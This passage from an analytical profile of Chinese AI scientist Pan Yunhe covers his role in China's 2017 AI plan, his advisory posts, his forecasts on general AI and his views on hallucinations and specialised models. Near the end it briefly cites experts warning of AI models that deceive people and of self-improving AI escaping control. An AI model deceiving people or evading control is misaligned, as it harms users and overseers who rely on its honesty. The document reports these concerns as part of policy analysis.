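But the plan covers far more than the paper. Its eight areas of basic theory are Pan's five directions plus advanced machine learning, quantum computing for AI and brain-inspired computing, which borrows from the way brains encode, remember and learn. It also deals with chips, language processing, virtual reality, tax incentives and new university courses. The State Council wanted AI to support military command and defence equipment, and to help officials detect changes in public psychology to maintain social stability.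 Pan proposed nothing comparable in his paper, although he did mention "intelligent security" as a use of cross-media AI.

The plan also set targets for three dates, including minimum sizes for the AI industry.

| Date | Main aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory and a world lead in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
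| 2030 | A world lead overall, as the main centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The targets were ambitious. The Future of Humanity Institute report cites a market estimate of about 15 billion yuan for the Chinese AI industry in 2017, so the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years. It also notes that the line between "core" and "related" industries is fuzzy, which makes success hard to check. According to a digest of Gong (2024), in *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development*, a 2020 assessment found the plan on track. Gong Ke was an insider who took part in that assessment and had joined an advisory group under Pan in 2018.

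The provisions on law, ethics and safety are another major addition. The State Council asked for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy protection, and ways of tracing who is responsible for an AI system. It also wanted early safety rules for driverless vehicles and service robots, and monitoring of AI's short-term effects on jobs and long-term effects on social ethics. It set a deadline of 2020 for the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas, and 2025 for the first laws and the ability to assess and control AI security. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, considered these provisions unusually foresighted. They were less impressed by the plan as a whole, which Creemers compared to a "Santa's list" of wishes with little explanation of how to fulfil them.

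Analysts disagree about whether the plan already aimed at general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that it did, citing a line in the plan about mathematical models for "general artificial intelligence". DigiChina translates the same phrase as "common AI", and the line is one item in a long list of research topics. At the briefing, Li Meng distinguished the new generation of AI from "strong AI" close to human intelligence, which he said international experts did not expect until around 2050. General AI was therefore at most a minor part of the plan in 2017.

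Pan's five directions later influenced which research was funded. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技创新 2030—"新一代人工智能"重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南* (the 2020 application guide for the AI megaproject) is organised around all five. It offered about 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks, and most applicants had to find matching money elsewhere. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" policy builds on the 2017 plan but puts more emphasis on using AI across the economy. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* describes its adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 as ambitious.

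### How much of the plan was Pan's work?

The official account of the drafting does not mention Pan. Li Meng named only Xu Kuangdi among the academicians behind the 2016 proposal. Li attributed the drafting to the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the main economic planning agency) and the CAE, under the vice-premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, and the State Council then approved the text.

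Pan may well have been among the unnamed academicians. He had served under Xu at the CAE, and officials might name only the most senior person in a group. Li Meng also said that the CAE's earlier research, presumably the study Pan led, had laid a good foundation for the plan.

Foreign accounts give more credit to institutions. Creemers and colleagues do not mention Pan, and see the science ministry as the main force behind the plan. They think the ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant, since the plan linked AI to nearly every other science programme and gave the ministry the office in charge of implementation. The Future of Humanity Institute report attributes AI 2.0 to the CAE. Neither account rules out a large role for Pan, because foreign analysts in 2017 and 2018 had little way of knowing who wrote which passage.

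The textual evidence is better than any of these accounts, and it supports a narrower claim than "architect of China's AI strategy". Pan was probably the most important single contributor to the plan's research framework. The five directions match too closely to be a coincidence, and his leadership of the CAE study explains how his ideas could have reached the text. There is no similar evidence that he shaped the industrial targets, the military sections or the provisions on law and ethics. Even the research framework came from a group, and a paper under Pan's name cannot show which of its ideas were his.

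Pan was right that data and cross-media learning would matter a great deal, but neither his paper nor the plan singled out large language models, which became the centre of the field a few years later. That is hardly surprising for 2016, but Pan's 2026 book, *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, surprisingly still has one chapter for each of the five directions and none with language models in its title.

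### Advising the government

The 2017 plan called for an expert committee to study long-term questions and to advise on and assess major AI policies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published profiles of the committee's 27 members. They were Pan and 16 other academicians, five people from industry, three researchers and two professors. Min Wanli, one of the industry members, told a Chinese newspaper that the committee's job was to give the government professional and strategic guidance, especially on developing the AI industry.

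The committee has no executive power. A separate office, with representatives of 15 ministries and commissions, carries out the plan, and a high-level Party and government group coordinates the work. CSET found Chinese media reports of only one event that the whole committee attended after the launch, the office's work conference in February 2019. The committee's advice may have been influential, but there is almost no public record of what it recommended or whether ministers listened. Pan's appointment shows that the science ministry valued him as an adviser, but it came four months after the plan, so it is only indirect evidence of any part he had in drafting it.

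In July 2018 the Ministry of Education made Pan chief of another advisory group, which helps universities with AI courses, research and links to industry. Four other members of the Strategic Advisory Committee joined him, according to CSET's translation of the ministry's notice. Wu Fei of Zhejiang University, a co-author of the 2008 cross-media paper, headed the working group that handled the advisory group's routine business. Pan evidently knew these colleagues well, which probably helped to spread his ideas through the universities.

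He also chairs the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance. *A Panorama of AI in China*, a translated alumni article from the University of Science and Technology of China, lists him and the computer scientist Shen Xiangyang as chairs of a network for young AI scientists. In 2020, members of the network published an article on the plan in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with Pan as corresponding author. They named a shortage of talent, an immature industry and unresolved ethical problems as the main obstacles to wider use of AI in China.

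Pan turned 80 in November 2026 and appears to have kept most of these posts. GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025) still listed him as director of the Strategic Advisory Committee in September 2025. The biography with his 2026 book lists that post as current, along with his posts in the Ministry of Education group, the AI industry alliance and the alliance for innovation in industrial design. The education post is the least certain, because the group's original term ended on 31 December 2020 and the biography gives no date for a renewal.

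## Public statements on general AI, risk and governance

Pan's positions gave him a public platform, which he has used mostly to discuss how AI should develop and what it is good for. He has said much less about what could go wrong. Five of his statements bear most directly on general AI and its dangers.

| Date | Occasion | Audience | Pan's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Paper on AI 2.0 in *Engineering* | Engineers and policymakers | Sole author |
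| June 2017 | World Intelligence Congress, Tianjin | Conference delegates | Speaker |
| June 2020 | Paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* | AI researchers abroad | Corresponding author for a group |
| December 2024 | Review of language models in *Engineering* | AI researchers and engineers | One of 20 authors |
| September 2025 | Remarks on large models | Not named in the news reports | Speaker |

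The 2016 paper is the fullest statement of Pan's own views, while the 2020 and 2024 papers are group work. Liu's article on the Tianjin congress has only one sentence on Pan's remarks, in which he said China wanted to use AI and automation for social development.

### The 60-year forecast

In 2016 Pan said that machines might surpass human intelligence in specialised fields, but that for general intelligence this was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years".

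He did not explain the number, which may simply mirror the 60 years of AI history he had just reviewed. The closest he came to giving a reason was his next point, that human intelligence is natural and biological and therefore different from AI. This is weak support for any date, because a machine can do a job differently from a person and still do it better. For example, Pan himself wrote that AlphaGo, which had just beaten Lee Sedol, had a strategy no human player could use.

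Pan's forecast was cautious even by Chinese standards. Li Meng, the vice-minister, spoke in 2017 of strong AI around 2050. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has since 2015 predicted general AI around 2045, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Their forecasts are a little closer to Pan's than they look, since they were about AI reaching human level and his was about AI surpassing it.

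Ten years later, 60 years looks far too long. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's AI model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

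Mathematics is a specialised field, so the proof alone is consistent with what Pan wrote. But Claude is a problem for his forecast because it is not a specialised system. AlphaGo could only play Go, whereas Claude also writes software and answers questions on most subjects. Machines have not overtaken people one field at a time, with a separate program for each. That was natural to expect in 2016, and it could make general intelligence seem very far away.

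How badly the forecast has aged depends on what "general intelligence" means. If it means intellectual work, machines already surpass most people at much of it, and it would be surprising if the rest took until 2076. If it includes physical work, machines have more left to achieve. In June 2026 Huang Tiejun expected robots to reach human level in everyday work within two or three years, but said they first needed a better grasp of physical common sense and lower energy use (智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), "A 70-minute conversation with Huang Tiejun"). Even if it takes twenty years longer than he expected, robots would reach that level well before 2076. If general intelligence has to work the way a human brain does, Pan may remain right indefinitely, but his forecast would then be little help in predicting what machines can do.

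### People and machines as a team

Pan was more interested in combining people with machines than in having them compete. He wrote that a person and a computer working together could form an augmented intelligence of "1 + 1 > 2", and gave driver-assisting vehicles, exoskeletons and wearable devices as early examples. He expected AI to become closely integrated into human life, and some of it to become part of the human body. He also expected it to make suggestions about production, resources and the environment and to help people manage cities, economies and financial risk, and he assumed that people would remain in charge.

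The formula is a slogan rather than a measurement, but a hypothetical example shows when it is roughly right. Suppose a doctor finds 80 of 100 tumours in a set of scans and a program finds 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will catch about eight of the ten that the program misses, and together they will find about 98. If the doctor misses the same ten, the team does no better than the program alone. The benefit depends on the person still catching things that the machine misses. Pan's point that the two intelligences differ is a good reason to expect this, but it does not guarantee that the benefit will last as machines improve.

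The Riemann proof supports both halves of this. Alpöge guided the approach at first, so the proof was joint work of the kind Pan had in mind. But Alpöge also said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The idea of people and AI working as a team has become common among Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, said in July 2026 that the key question was how people could form better teams with AI. China News Weekly (2026) reported the speech in *知名院士，发出警醒* ("A well-known academician sounds a warning") and suggested that AI might soon propose hypotheses and run experiments while scientists ask the questions and judge the results. That would leave people a narrower role than Pan described.

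### False outputs and specialised models

Pan's later statements deal with large language models. He was one of two corresponding authors of *Knowledge-Empowered, Collaborative, and Co-Evolving AI Models* (Wu, Shen, Bäck and colleagues, 2024), which lists the main weaknesses of these models as outdated information, invented content, high running costs, opacity and poor accuracy in specialist fields. The paper proposes adding explicit knowledge, combining large models with small specialised ones, and letting models learn from each other. The first proposal continues Pan's work on multiple knowledge representation.

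On 27 September 2025 he returned to the subject in remarks reported in two short wire items. He said that specialised large models were becoming increasingly important and that developers had to solve the problem of "illusions", usually called hallucinations in English (GMT8 Press' *Special large models are becoming increasingly important* (2025)). A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, which can be false. Pan warned that this could cause serious problems in engineering, science and technology. An invented load limit for a steel beam, for instance, could bring down a building.

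His remedy was to train specialised models on professional and textbook-quality data. This should help where a model has not learned a subject properly, but it probably isn't enough. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, on too many examples with unfamiliar facts could make the model overfit, so that it learned those examples but performed worse elsewhere.

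Wu and colleagues also describe a method that leaves the model unchanged. When a user asks a question, the program searches a trusted collection and gives the model the most relevant documents to answer from. It represents the question as a list of numbers, *q*, and each document as another list, *d*, then picks the documents with the highest scores *q* · *d* = Σ *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. Engineers can update the collection without retraining anything. In tests on general questions, the method produced more specific and accurate answers than several models that didn't use it.

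Another approach is to check the output. An invented step in the Riemann proof would have failed in Lean. Engineers can test and simulate a design, but these checks are seldom as complete, so Pan's concern about engineering is reasonable.

### From specialist to generalist

Developers usually start with a general model and adapt it to a field, but Pan suggested that they could also start with mature specialised models and train them together into a general one. He thought this might be "more natural", because people become specialists first and generalists later (GMT8 Press' *Moving from specialized large models to universal large models* (2025)).

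Developers built the leading language models in the opposite order, first training them on an enormous and varied body of text and then adding specialist knowledge through fine-tuning, retrieval or instructions. This order is practical because a model that already handles language and common knowledge needs far fewer examples to learn a specialty. The comparison with people is also weak, because most people have years of general schooling before they specialise.

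Some existing techniques do resemble Pan's proposal. In a "mixture of experts", a model contains several sub-networks, the experts, and a gating network decides how much each contributes to the output *y* for an input *x*:

*y* = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. Mixtral 8×7B has eight experts in each layer and 47 billion parameters, and it equals or beats the larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. But its developers trained the experts and the gating network together rather than starting with eight finished specialists, so Mixtral is not a test of Pan's route.

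Model merging is closer. The simplest version averages the parameters of *n* trained models, θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/*n*. If a parameter is 0.9 in a chemistry model and −0.9 in a law model, the average of zero may work for neither. Wu and colleagues report that plain averaging often performs badly for this reason, and that newer methods weight the models or remove less important parameters first. They also describe training in which two models learn from each other. This is perhaps what Pan meant by training specialists together.

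Nine months before Pan's remarks, a review he co-authored had named the main obstacles: researchers still had a poor theoretical understanding of merging, especially for models trained on different data or tasks, and it required a lot of computing power. Pan offered the route as an option, not as an account of how today's models came about. It is worth trying as a research proposal, but there is little evidence so far that it would be smoother.

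### Risk and governance

The dangers Pan described in 2025 were mistakes by a tool that people rely on. In 2016 he had mentioned a much larger one, writing that several famous scientists had warned in newspapers that AI could end the human race or overtake people within 100 years. He neither endorsed nor disputed this. He mentioned the warnings while discussing the excitement over AlphaGo, but both articles he cited are about the physicist Stephen Hawking and date from 2014 and 2015, before the match. Pan's forecast is compatible with Hawking's, since machines could overtake people after 60 years but within 100.

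Pan ended the paper by suggesting that scientists and think tanks in different countries cooperate on the "appropriate development" of AI, because of its great influence on human development. He proposed no rules, limits or institutions. The suggestion is too general to count as an early version of the safety provisions in the 2017 plan, which came seven months later.

The group papers add a little. The 2020 paper, by authors from 12 Chinese institutions (Synced, 2020), mentions unresolved ethical problems. The 2024 review's section on security and privacy covers attacks on models that several organisations train together. If hospitals share model updates instead of patient records, for example, an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the records from the updates. Adding random noise protects the patients but can make the model worse. Attackers can also send false updates to sabotage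 the model. These are real security problems, but they have little to do with whether people could lose control of AI.

A brief search found no statement by Pan from 2023 to 2026 on AI ethics, jobs, regulation or loss of control, but he may well have discussed these subjects in committee meetings or in speeches that were not published online.

Other Chinese scientists have been much more outspoken. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He told 沈 (2023), in an interview for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, that six months was too short to deal with the risks, and that the threat from AI might be more urgent than climate change. That July he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. MIRI, an American research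 institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI, quotes this speech in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), along with a 2025 warning by Andrew Yao about "existential risks" from models that deceive people. Yao evidently sees no conflict between this warning and wanting people and AI to work as a team. The memo does not mention Pan, but it is only a short selection of encouraging statements.

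Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University is a closer comparison. Like Pan, he entered AI in 1978, thinks deep learning is too opaque and unreliable, and wants to combine knowledge with data. But he has drawn conclusions about control that Pan has not drawn in public. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. Logogram points out that Zhang is also chief scientist of an AI security company, which gives him some incentive to stress the problem.

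Huang Tiejun signed the same letter as Zeng and in 2026 called self-improving AI feasible but not controllable, though he opposed exaggerating the threat. Wu Hequan, a member of Pan's academy, discussed how to reduce the risks of AI agents in an interview that China Daily published in English as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Like Pan, he described language models as systems that produce the most probable output.

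It is hard to know how far Pan's statements reflect his office rather than his own views. Logogram argues that prominent Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party policy and sometimes repeat messages they are told to promote, but have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled. Both 2025 wire reports introduce Pan by his official titles, and his emphasis on specialised models suited that year's "AI Plus" policy of spreading AI through the economy. But he had worked on putting expert knowledge into machines since the 1980s, so he very likely believed what he said.

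People in official posts can still warn about extinction. Zeng sits on a national AI governance committee, according to SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a conference profile. Risk is a natural subject for him in that role, whereas Pan's committee advises on strategy and industry. By July 2026 Xi Jinping was calling for measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI notes, so a senior adviser could clearly have raised the subject by then.
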